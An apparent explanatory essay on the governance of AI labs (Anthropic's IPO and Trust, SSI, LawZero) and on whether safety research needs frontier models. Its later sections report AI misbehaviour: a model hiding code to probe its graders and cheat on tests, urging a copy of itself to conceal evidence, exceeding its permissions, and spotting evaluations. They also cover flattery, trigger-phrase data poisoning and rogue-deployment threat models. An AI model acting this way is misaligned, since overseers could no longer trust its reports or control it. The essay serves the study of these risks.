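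Anthropic's stock market flotation in 2026 shifted power from investors towards the founders. The company filed its prospectus publicly in October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The table draws on The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

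| Holder | Say over the board | Other shareholder votes | Financial return from these shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | Generally none | None |
| The seven co-founders, through a joint company | 50.1% of the vote for the other three directors | 50.1% | None, though the founders also own ordinary shares |
| Owners of ordinary shares, including the public | 49.9% of the vote for the other three directors | 49.9% | Yes |
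| Special shares for strategic business partners | None | Generally none | Yes |
| Special shares for other employees | Limited | Limited | None, though employees may also own ordinary shares |

The founders decide by majority how to cast their joint vote, so any four of them can outvote every other shareholder on general matters. Public investors cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms when most of the founders have gone and their special share lapses. An outsider would then need several years to replace the whole board.

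If changing the Trust still takes a supermajority of general votes, investors can no longer do it without the founders, and the founders' special share would not be enough on its own. This protects the trustees from outside investors, but it also lets the company's most senior executives block the removal of trustees who have become too close to them.

Nobody outside Anthropic has seen the Trust overrule the company's management. On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that it would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He gave no measure outsiders could use to tell whether Anthropic had kept the promise.

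### Did each departure add a competitor?

Critics argue that each group of founders set out to make AI safer and ended up adding another competitor to the race. Google's purchase of DeepMind helped prompt the founding of OpenAI, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic. Later departures led to Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded, and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab. Gioino notes that neither of these newer companies created a separate body to guard its mission.

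Anthropic's finances leave little doubt that it became a competitor. It raised about $124 million in 2021, and its total had reached $1.45 billion by mid-2023. In a leaked pitch to investors that year, it sought up to $5 billion more to build models that could "begin to automate large portions of the economy", according to Vox. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that the company was worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026).

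Anthropic also took customers from OpenAI, where its founders had worked, and this gave OpenAI more reason to hurry its next models. OpenAI had half of the business market for AI models in 2023. Two years later it had 25 per cent and Anthropic had 32 per cent, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025).

The early release dates are more favourable to Anthropic. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to selected customers in March 2023 and to the general public in July. So OpenAI started the commercial race in chatbots, and Anthropic joined within months. OpenAI's effect on Google also looks larger. Its founders had feared Google's lead, but ChatGPT led Google to reorganise its AI research around competing with OpenAI.

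Founding a new lab also takes people away from the old one. Members of Amodei's group had led the work on GPT-3, the language model behind OpenAI's first commercial service, and OpenAI might have moved faster if they had stayed. At first, the new lab added less talent to the race than its size suggested, because a group of its researchers had moved from OpenAI. The larger increase came later, when investors gave both companies enough money to hire thousands more people.

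### Would someone else have built it anyway?

The founders' main defence is the usual argument for engagement, that somebody would have built advanced AI anyway. Anthropic adds that a successful safety-minded lab can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices. People dispute whether rivals have done so, but Amodei described this aim at the flotation, saying he wanted to improve the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time."

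Some defenders go further and argue that an early start was safer. Chips improve every year, so if companies had begun training large language models later, they would have started with much more powerful hardware. The models might then have gone from weak to dangerous faster, leaving researchers fewer generations to study. Critics reply that the race itself drew enormous sums into chip-making, so a later start would also have slowed progress in hardware.

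The labs' commercial success can't settle how much they sped up the whole field. Anthropic's market share, for example, measures only how customers divided their spending among the labs. Without Anthropic, some of the money it raised would surely have gone to other AI companies. Amazon and Google supplied much of its early funding, and both had reason to want a strong alternative to OpenAI, which had tied itself to Microsoft. They might have backed a less careful team instead. Or they might have found no team as good, in which case OpenAI would have faced less pressure for several years.

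The outcomes of the founders' alternatives are just as uncertain. If Amodei had stayed at OpenAI, its safety-minded staff would have been stronger in November 2023, and the board might have found more support among employees. But Amodei's group would also have kept making OpenAI's models more capable. Researchers can isolate the effect of one extra lab in a formal model of the race, but only by assuming how the other labs would respond, which is the point in dispute. Even with a reliable estimate of the lost time, people would still have to weigh extra years against a more careful builder, the trade-off Astral Codex Ten described.

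The claim that each departure added a competitor is therefore correct for OpenAI and Anthropic, and there is good evidence that both made the competition fiercer. Nobody knows how much earlier powerful AI arrived as a result. Whatever the answer, the "anyway" defence also has a weakness. Altman used it about Google in 2015, and the founders of every later lab could use it about the labs before them. If each group enters because it expects the others to go ahead, together they can create the race each took for granted.

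### What made a structure hold or give way

The need for capital did the most to weaken these protections. DeepMind's founders gave up ownership. OpenAI restructured twice when it needed more money than its existing structure could attract, and Fried argues that nobody free to design it from scratch would have chosen the result. Anthropic designed its structure early, and by 2026 investors wanted its shares enough to accept weak voting rights. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of the company at the offer price, yet neither can outvote the founders.

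Anthropic's board would keep its seats if it stopped selling a dangerous model, but the company would still owe the money it has committed to spend. According to The Tech Portal, an amended prospectus put Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease computing power and other infrastructure at about $895 billion, well above the figure in the earlier draft. Almost $70 billion is due within a year.

It also matters who can change the rules. Alphabet could refuse DeepMind's requests on its own. OpenAI had to satisfy two public officials before it could remove its non-profit from control, which is largely why that control survived. The officials could agree to weaker terms later, and Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to, should its current structure put off investors in a stock market flotation. Anthropic's Trust depends more on private enforcement. The company and certain large, long-standing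 groups of shareholders can enforce the Trust's agreement, but they may not want to when safety conflicts with profit.

Fried and Reiter's comparison with Ben & Jerry's shows how an owner can get around guardians it cannot easily dismiss. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to end sales by the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever left the board members in their seats but took Israeli sales out of their control by giving the licensee permanent rights to the brand there. It later spun off its whole ice cream business.

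In 2023, OpenAI's directors had a clear right to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not run the company without its employees. Anthropic's trustees have a weaker right, because they must act through directors, and they would face the same difficulty if the staff sided with management. A board that wants to stop a project needs enough researchers and engineers who will accept its decision and keep working there.

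Employees' equity can turn them against withholding a profitable model. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading, but most must keep the rest for up to 180 days, so withholding such a model during that time would cost many of them money. Staff who have already sold enough to be financially secure may find it easier to support such a decision, or to resign if the company refuses to make it. The founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. This reduces their personal gain from a high share price, but the charities would still benefit from one.

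Anthropic's and OpenAI's overseers also have different financial interests. Anthropic's trustees earn nothing from the company's growth. The OpenAI Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If the Foundation's safety committee halts an important release, the Foundation may have less to spend on its charitable work.

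## Can a lab without products stay at the frontier?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each tried to protect safety by changing who controls a company that sells AI. Ilya Sutskever instead tried to run a lab without selling products. A month after leaving OpenAI in May 2024, he founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI is the clearest test so far of whether a lab can work on the most advanced AI without revenue from customers.

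### One goal and one product

Safe Superintelligence's founding statement commits it to "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Fortune (2024) reported that the founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever used "safe" to mean something like nuclear safety, not the content moderation that internet companies call "trust and safety".

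SSI's investors pay for its research now in return for a share of a company that would be worth a fortune if it succeeded. SSI says this business model insulates its work from the market. James Cham, a venture capitalist who had not invested, called it "super-high risk" in a Wall Street Journal report relayed in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*.

SSI promises to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but it gives no way to measure this, so outsiders cannot tell when it would have to slow down. If its plan worked, the first system the public saw from SSI would be the most powerful AI in existence.

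### Money, staff and chips

SSI raised its first $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion. It raised another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). By then, its investors included Nvidia and Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. SSI had about 20 employees at the time and discouraged them from naming the company on their LinkedIn profiles. People who came for interviews had to leave their phones in a cage that blocks radio signals, JNS reports.

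Meta offered to buy SSI in 2025. Sutskever later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had refused, but that Gross, then SSI's chief executive, "in some sense said yes". Gross left for Meta, which gave him a chance to turn his stake into cash, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. The refusal is good evidence that Sutskever could put the plan ahead of a sale. But Meta still hired Gross, so having no products did not protect SSI from competition for staff. Sutskever said nobody else from SSI had joined Meta.

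On 27 July 2026 Safe Superintelligence and NVIDIA (2026) announced a partnership that would raise SSI's compute tenfold, using Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia also invested an undisclosed sum, reported to be $5 billion, which would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion (eWeek, *Nvidia Invests Reported $5B in Ilya Sutskever’s SSI*, 2026). SSI had roughly 50 employees at the time. Nvidia agreed to the deal after "rare access" to SSI's research, and the two companies will work together to improve Nvidia's hardware. Any improvements would presumably also reach SSI's rivals, since many of them buy the same chips.

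### Is that enough compute?

Sutskever argued in the interview with Patel, published on 25 November 2025, that SSI, which had raised $3 billion by then, was not as far behind as its funding suggested. Larger labs spend much of their compute on serving customers. They also need salespeople and engineers to support their products, and their researchers have to work on product features. In his view, what these labs have left for research is much closer to SSI's budget.

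Patel replied with public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting the cost of serving customers. That was more each year than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that the larger labs spread their research over many more projects, so each project gets a smaller share. This may be true, but it doesn't show how much of the gap remains.

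His other argument was that a new idea does not need the largest computer. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current boom, ran on two graphics chips. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on no more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after researchers had tested it on larger and larger machines. He asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which one would work at that scale.

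Sutskever granted that more compute helps in building the best system, as opposed to proving that an idea works. The Nvidia deal suggests that SSI had moved from proving ideas to building. He said in July that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up" and that a large Nvidia computer would let it do so.

SSI has not disclosed its starting point, so outsiders cannot turn "tenfold" into a number of chips. Its rivals are growing too. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026, and at that pace it would grow tenfold in a little over two years. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects SSI to have enough computing capacity to draw 0.29 gigawatts of electricity in 2028, and to reach a frontier-class model around April 2031. These forecasts rest on very little public information.

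SSI can survive for a long time because its staff is small. Even at $2 million a year each, 50 people would cost $100 million a year, and $8 billion would pay them for decades. But the same $8 billion would cover Anthropic's compute bill for only about ten weeks at its third-quarter 2026 rate. SSI can afford to wait, or it can train models at the largest scale for a short time, but it can't do both unless it raises far more money or a discovery makes frontier models much cheaper to build.

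Such a discovery might not keep SSI ahead for long. Sutskever expects that once a company shows a new kind of AI, its rivals will see that something different is possible and try to work out how it was done. SSI's rivals would have more chips than SSI to use in copying the discovery.

### Sutskever's second thoughts

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever answered, "Maybe." He still saw the appeal of avoiding the "rat race", in which companies have to make difficult trade-offs to keep up, but he gave two reasons why the plan might change.

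One was the practical concern that building superintelligence might take a long time. He estimated that an AI that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away. Twenty years is a long time for investors to wait for a first product.

His other reason was that people need to see powerful AI. Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, because even most people who work on AI struggle to imagine systems that don't yet exist. Reading an essay about such a system has much less effect than watching one work. He predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, governments and the public would want to act, fierce competitors would work together on safety, and the labs would become "much more paranoid". If he is right, a lab that hides its best system until the end withholds the evidence most likely to make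 other people careful.

Patel also argued that aircraft and software became safer largely because people used them and fixed the failures. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot to superintelligence would end in a gradual release, so the question was what a lab should release first.

His idea of superintelligence also makes the original plan harder to carry out. He described a system that starts out like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", eager and quick but ignorant, and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the work. SSI could not finish all the safety work before release, because much of the system's learning would happen afterwards and would change what SSI had tested.

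There is little sign that Sutskever was preparing the public for a product when he gave a safety argument for releasing them. SSI has released nothing in the year since, and he said only that his change of mind might affect the company's plans. A sceptic could still point out that the argument is convenient for a company with no income. When asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that the answer would "reveal itself".

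### The August rumour

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has a stake in SSI, said on a podcast that the company would launch a model that month. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, repeated the claim on 26 August and added that some people in the field believed SSI was already testing the model in secret. It also reported that an unnamed researcher at the University of Toronto claimed to have used an anonymous company's model, which remembered 15 years of the researcher's writing. According to these rumours, SSI's model could update its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, while reading a document. Current models generally keep the same weights after training.

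SSI did not confirm any of this, and no launch followed. FutureSearch (2026) found that by 14 November SSI had gone 29 months without releasing a model, product, paper or public demonstration. SSI had posted no news since the Nvidia deal. FutureSearch put the chance of any such release or announcement before the end of the year at 5 per cent.

The rumoured design would be hard to make safe. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told Globes that constant learning could change a model's nature in unexpected ways. A lab could test such a model thoroughly before release and still not know how it would behave after a year of use. The same problem applies to the fast learner Sutskever described to Patel, whether or not SSI has built one.

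### Investors without a product to judge

Globes also reported that some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The newspaper named no source, so this is weak evidence. Baker's public prediction is better evidence that at least one investor was eager for a launch.

Either way, investors have power over SSI whenever it needs more money or chips. A lab with products can point to its sales, but SSI has to persuade investors that its research will pay off. To get Nvidia's chips, it had to open up research that it had shown to almost nobody. This pressure comes every year or two, when SSI raises money, rather than every few weeks, when a rival releases a new model. For more than two years, the pressure has been weak enough for SSI to turn down a buyer and ignore a widely reported launch date, so it has been sheltered from product cycles so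 far.

Outsiders cannot tell whether SSI has used that shelter for safety. Anyone can test OpenAI's released models, and the public learned that OpenAI had broken its promise of compute for safety because half a dozen people spoke to a journalist. SSI has no released model to test and only about 50 people who could speak. It has also published no research that would let anyone check whether safety is ahead of capability. Nvidia has seen some of the work, but it earns money when SSI scales up. FutureSearch notes that Sutskever has left open publishing work on the safety of superintelligence while keeping the rest private, but SSI had published none by mid-November.

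### LawZero's "Scientist AI"

Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, has also separated itself from the market, but is trying to build a different kind of AI. Its Scientist AI is meant to be non-agentic, which means it would answer questions about the world without pursuing goals of its own.

LawZero's first donors included Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Bengio expected their nearly $30 million to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). The Gates Foundation then gave a grant, and the total passed $35 million by August 2025, according to Hemmadi's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (2025). In September 2026, LawZero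 (2026) announced up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) from Canada and Germany.

LawZero's main published result is a theoretical argument that an AI of this kind would be safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, start from the worry that a model trained to imitate people may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Training it to win people's approval adds a reason to tell them what they want to hear. Their design tries to remove both causes in three steps:

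1. **Sorting the data.** Software turns most text into a record that somebody made a claim. The sentence "this drug works" becomes "this author wrote, on this date, that the drug works". The model then has to explain why people say things, and has less reason to talk as they do.
2. **Training a predictor.** The model learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, written P₀(· | Dₙ): the probabilities that a perfectly consistent reasoner would reach by starting from prior beliefs P₀ and updating them on the data Dₙ. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it.
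3. **Checking for harm.** Before the system gives an answer or lets an AI agent act, the predictor estimates how much more likely harm would become than if the system did nothing. If the increase passes a set limit, the system withholds the answer or blocks the action.

To get past this check, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible predictors do this, and that no reward in training would push the model towards one of them. From these assumptions they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

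The paper's conclusion depends heavily on assumptions, including that dangerous predictors are rare, which it argues but does not prove. It also states what the data-sorting step must achieve without giving a complete method. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse or errors caused by too little data or compute, and someone could still make the predictor part of an AI agent. LawZero was still developing Scientist AI in September 2026, so its result so far is a published argument that critics can examine in detail, while SSI has offered nothing comparable.

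### Why LawZero may need fewer chips

LawZero's first goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) quotes LawZero's vice-president, Catherine Saine, who imagines working with companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere. The companies would pay to train the large models, and LawZero would pay only for the part that checks them. According to Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic 'Scientist AI'*, LawZero also planned to test its methods first on open-source models, which saves it from training a large model of its own.

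The size of this saving is uncertain because a guardrail has to recognise danger in the plans of the model it is checking. Bengio and colleagues treat honesty and accuracy as separate questions, and accuracy depends partly on compute. A small Scientist AI could be completely honest and still fail to see that a series of ordinary-looking steps would end in a cyberattack. The guardrail may therefore have to grow as agents become more capable. Saine also said LawZero might eventually build "a totally new model" as an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude, which would bring its costs much closer to those of a frontier lab.

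LawZero has not given up on selling products, either. Patriquin found that its roughly 40 staff were developing products as well as doing research, though they had not decided what the product would be. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, said they would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's. LawZero's donors could accept that outcome, but SSI's investors would lose their money if nobody bought what SSI made.

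### What each kind of funding buys

Private investors can provide far more money than donors or governments have so far, even to a lab with nothing to sell. Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The table shows how long each sum would cover Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at the rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter it reached in the third quarter of 2026.

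| Funding | Kind | Amount | Time at Anthropic's rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI, all rounds to July 2026 | Investors | About $8 billion | About 10 weeks | Singh |
| AMI, first round | Investors | $1.03 billion | 9 to 10 days | Bloomberg |
| LawZero, September 2026 | Two governments | Up to C$300 million | About 2 days | LawZero |
| LawZero, at launch | Donors | Nearly $30 million | Less than 7 hours | Campus Technology |

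The comparison makes the smaller labs look somewhat worse off than they are, because just under a third of Anthropic's compute serves customers, paying or not. Excluding that compute would lengthen each of the times by less than half.

LawZero will use some of the public money for its own computing centre in Canada, with Hypertec and 5C, but has not disclosed the centre's size. The same two companies and Mila, the Montreal institute from which LawZero grew, have launched a separate $250 million research hub with up to 3 megawatts of capacity, according to TechIntelPro. That is about a hundredth of the capacity FutureSearch expects SSI to have in 2028. On the day Nvidia announced its investment in SSI, it also donated computing to LawZero, but LawZero (2026) did not disclose how much.

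Donors and governments do not need a financial return, so LawZero can publish its methods without lowering the value of anyone's shares. But public money has its own conditions. Bengio meant LawZero to be free of government pressure too, yet Canada and Germany have now promised about six times as much as donors were known to have given by August 2025. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec* reports that Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million. Ministers from both countries described the project as a way to strengthen their technological sovereignty. They may want a national AI system to show for the money, while LawZero's research might require something less impressive, such as a better guardrail for American models.

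## Does safety research need frontier models and real users?

Safe Superintelligence has no customers, and LawZero planned to test its methods first on models that anyone can download. People who favour engagement object that researchers at such organisations lose touch with what they are supposed to study. The objection combines two claims, that safety researchers need the strongest models and that they need to see what happens when the public uses models. A lab can meet either condition without the other. A developer has its strongest models for weeks or months before any customer does, and a company with an outdated model can still have millions of users.

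### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

The best-known argument for frontier access is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic believed that safety research advances mainly through experiments on real models. It granted that this alone would not require frontier models, since small ones might teach the same lessons, but it gave four reasons to expect otherwise:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.
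- Some safety methods work only on large models. Examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers using written principles, and debate, in which models argue while a person judges.
- Researchers need to see how problems and safety methods change as models grow.
- If future models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

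Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Vox in 2023 that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the need for experiments on frontier models. Vox pointed out that this argument suits a company trying to raise billions. Anthropic itself acknowledged that research done for safety might bring dangerous technology into use sooner.

The point about methods that need large models has since weakened, because anyone can now download a model large enough for them. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, compared open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, with closed ones. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Outsiders can now experiment on models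 far stronger than any that existed when Anthropic made its case.

Anthropic's other reasons for working with frontier models apply to whichever models are strongest at the time, so improvements in open models don't weaken them. Open models' lag of a few months may also matter more than it used to, because at least one leading lab is improving its models faster than before.

### Findings that needed a lab's own models

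METR, the non-profit evaluator, documented that acceleration at Anthropic. It spent about 11 weeks in 2026 studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff, and tracked the scores of Anthropic's models on an index that combines many benchmarks. The scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that figure very uncertain.

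The data included several unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, argues that with public models alone, one could still have read the data as steady progress with a single jump when Mythos appeared. But Anthropic had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times before METR added the newest models, so those models mainly strengthened an existing finding. METR relied more heavily on inside access to estimate the cause of the acceleration, which public scores could not have revealed.

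In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its submissions to find out about the secret tests that would grade it. METR also estimated Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure, when it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either number a sound measurement.

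OpenAI also told METR about incidents that occurred while its own staff were using Sol. In some, Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR could not have found these incidents by testing Sol from outside, because OpenAI found them by monitoring its own systems.

### Findings that did not

Outside researchers made a surprising discovery in 2025. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for. On a selected set of questions about other subjects, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security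 class.

Betley's group used a training service that OpenAI sold to the public, and also found the same effect in open-weight models. Other outside researchers then reproduced it in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. OpenAI's researchers, who could look inside GPT-4o, found internal patterns that helped explain the change. Outsiders made the discovery without special access, but they relied on a commercial product that a lab with nothing to sell would not have offered.

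AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in a model's training text. The team trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 planted documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Attacking a bigger model might therefore be no harder. Anthropic had given questions like this, about what changes as models grow, as a reason for frontier access. Experiments on small models settled only part of the question, because nobody knows whether the pattern continues up to frontier models.

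In October 2026 AISI published a study of open-weight models that work with proteins. Filtering dangerous material out of the models' training data was an effective safeguard, but further training could sometimes undo it. Open weights suit this kind of test because researchers can retrain the model as an attacker would.

All three outside findings are about how training leads to a kind of behaviour, which researchers can study in any model that shows it. METR's findings are about particular models and one company in 2026. Researchers can use small models to learn that a danger is possible long before it matters, but they can't tell from those models whether a lab's newest system already has the problem.

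### What users reveal

Iterative deployment means releasing a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and using what developers learn from each release to make the next one safer. Its supporters argue that millions of users will find problems that no test team would think to look for.

For example, in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a small trial with users. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

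That case supports iterative deployment, but it also shows a danger in learning from users. OpenAI trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that these had probably helped cause the flattery. A lab without customers would have had fewer chances to notice the fault, but also less reason to train a model on users' approval.

Researchers can get some evidence about how people use AI without selling anything. AISI studied 177,000 tools made for AI agents to learn what jobs people give the agents. OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-5.6's misbehaviour by simulating its deployment with traffic from inside the company. But a lab's engineers are unlike the general public, so internal traffic would be a poor way to find out how a chatbot affects a lonely teenager. Releasing models also shows people outside the lab what AI can do, which is largely why Sutskever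 came to favour gradual release.

### What nobody should learn by release

Learning from users works only if the first failures are small enough to survive and someone notices them in time. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Testing that risk through a public release would have meant letting criminals try to use Mythos that way. Anthropic instead gave AISI access, and AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

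Anthropic later launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards, for general use. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that three days after the launch, the US government issued a directive over a possible way around the safeguards. Anthropic called the flaw narrow but suspended the model, which it could do because customers used Fable 5 through Anthropic's own service. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

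A lesson from one accident may also be too specific to prevent others. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it had permission to do. Sol, without the safeguards used in its released version, did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Later that September, AISI simulated a different attack, in which an agent tampers with software that other people rely on. Astra attempted this without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It may have learned to avoid the kind of misbehaviour OpenAI tested for without becoming more careful in general. Astra could often tell when it was being tested, which makes its score of 0 per cent even harder to trust.

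### What METR can see

An outside body with access to unreleased models could, in principle, study frontier models without building or selling any. METR has come closest to this. It runs on donations and takes no payment from the labs, though they give it free use of their models.

OpenAI gave METR both the finished Sol model and a version without the usual safeguards to test, along with the model's unedited written reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

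METR had better terms for a joint study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. All four provided their most capable internal models, and none had the right to approve the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make it very hard to stop.

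The terms still favoured the companies. Any of them could have left the study without the public finding out, and each could remove private information about itself. METR admitted that its need for good relations with the labs had affected its judgement about which removals to contest. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant. A regulator with a legal right of access would have less reason to accommodate the companies.

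Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful in its study of the company's research speed, according to Infobae. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable safety argument, but without the evidence, the public has to take METR's word for much of what it found.

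Access has not stopped METR from criticising the companies that grant it. METR (2026) judged in May that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR published that finding in November, after Anthropic had spent months building the models involved. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

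Access before a release can also be short. METR had GPT-5 for four weeks before its launch in August 2025. That was the longest documented period among the recent models compared in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. It only just met the standard in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists at least 20 working days as appropriate for most such tests.

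### What the UK's AI Security Institute can see

AISI has about 100 staff and £360 million of government money, but no regulatory power. According to The New York Times, AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading models were trained. They do get considerable access to the finished systems. OpenAI gave them versions of GPT-5 that did not refuse harmful requests, along with the written reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse, according to Burges Salmon, a law firm. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 and a related agent, and OpenAI used the findings to improve its safeguards.

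This access depends on voluntary agreements, and AISI has sometimes gone without it. British MPs reported in 2024 that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). Google DeepMind did not give AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro before its launch in 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners but not to AISI, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director said that no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

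Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold further new models from AISI until American officials had tested them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A separate safety body can therefore lose access because of a foreign government, even when the lab is willing to grant it.

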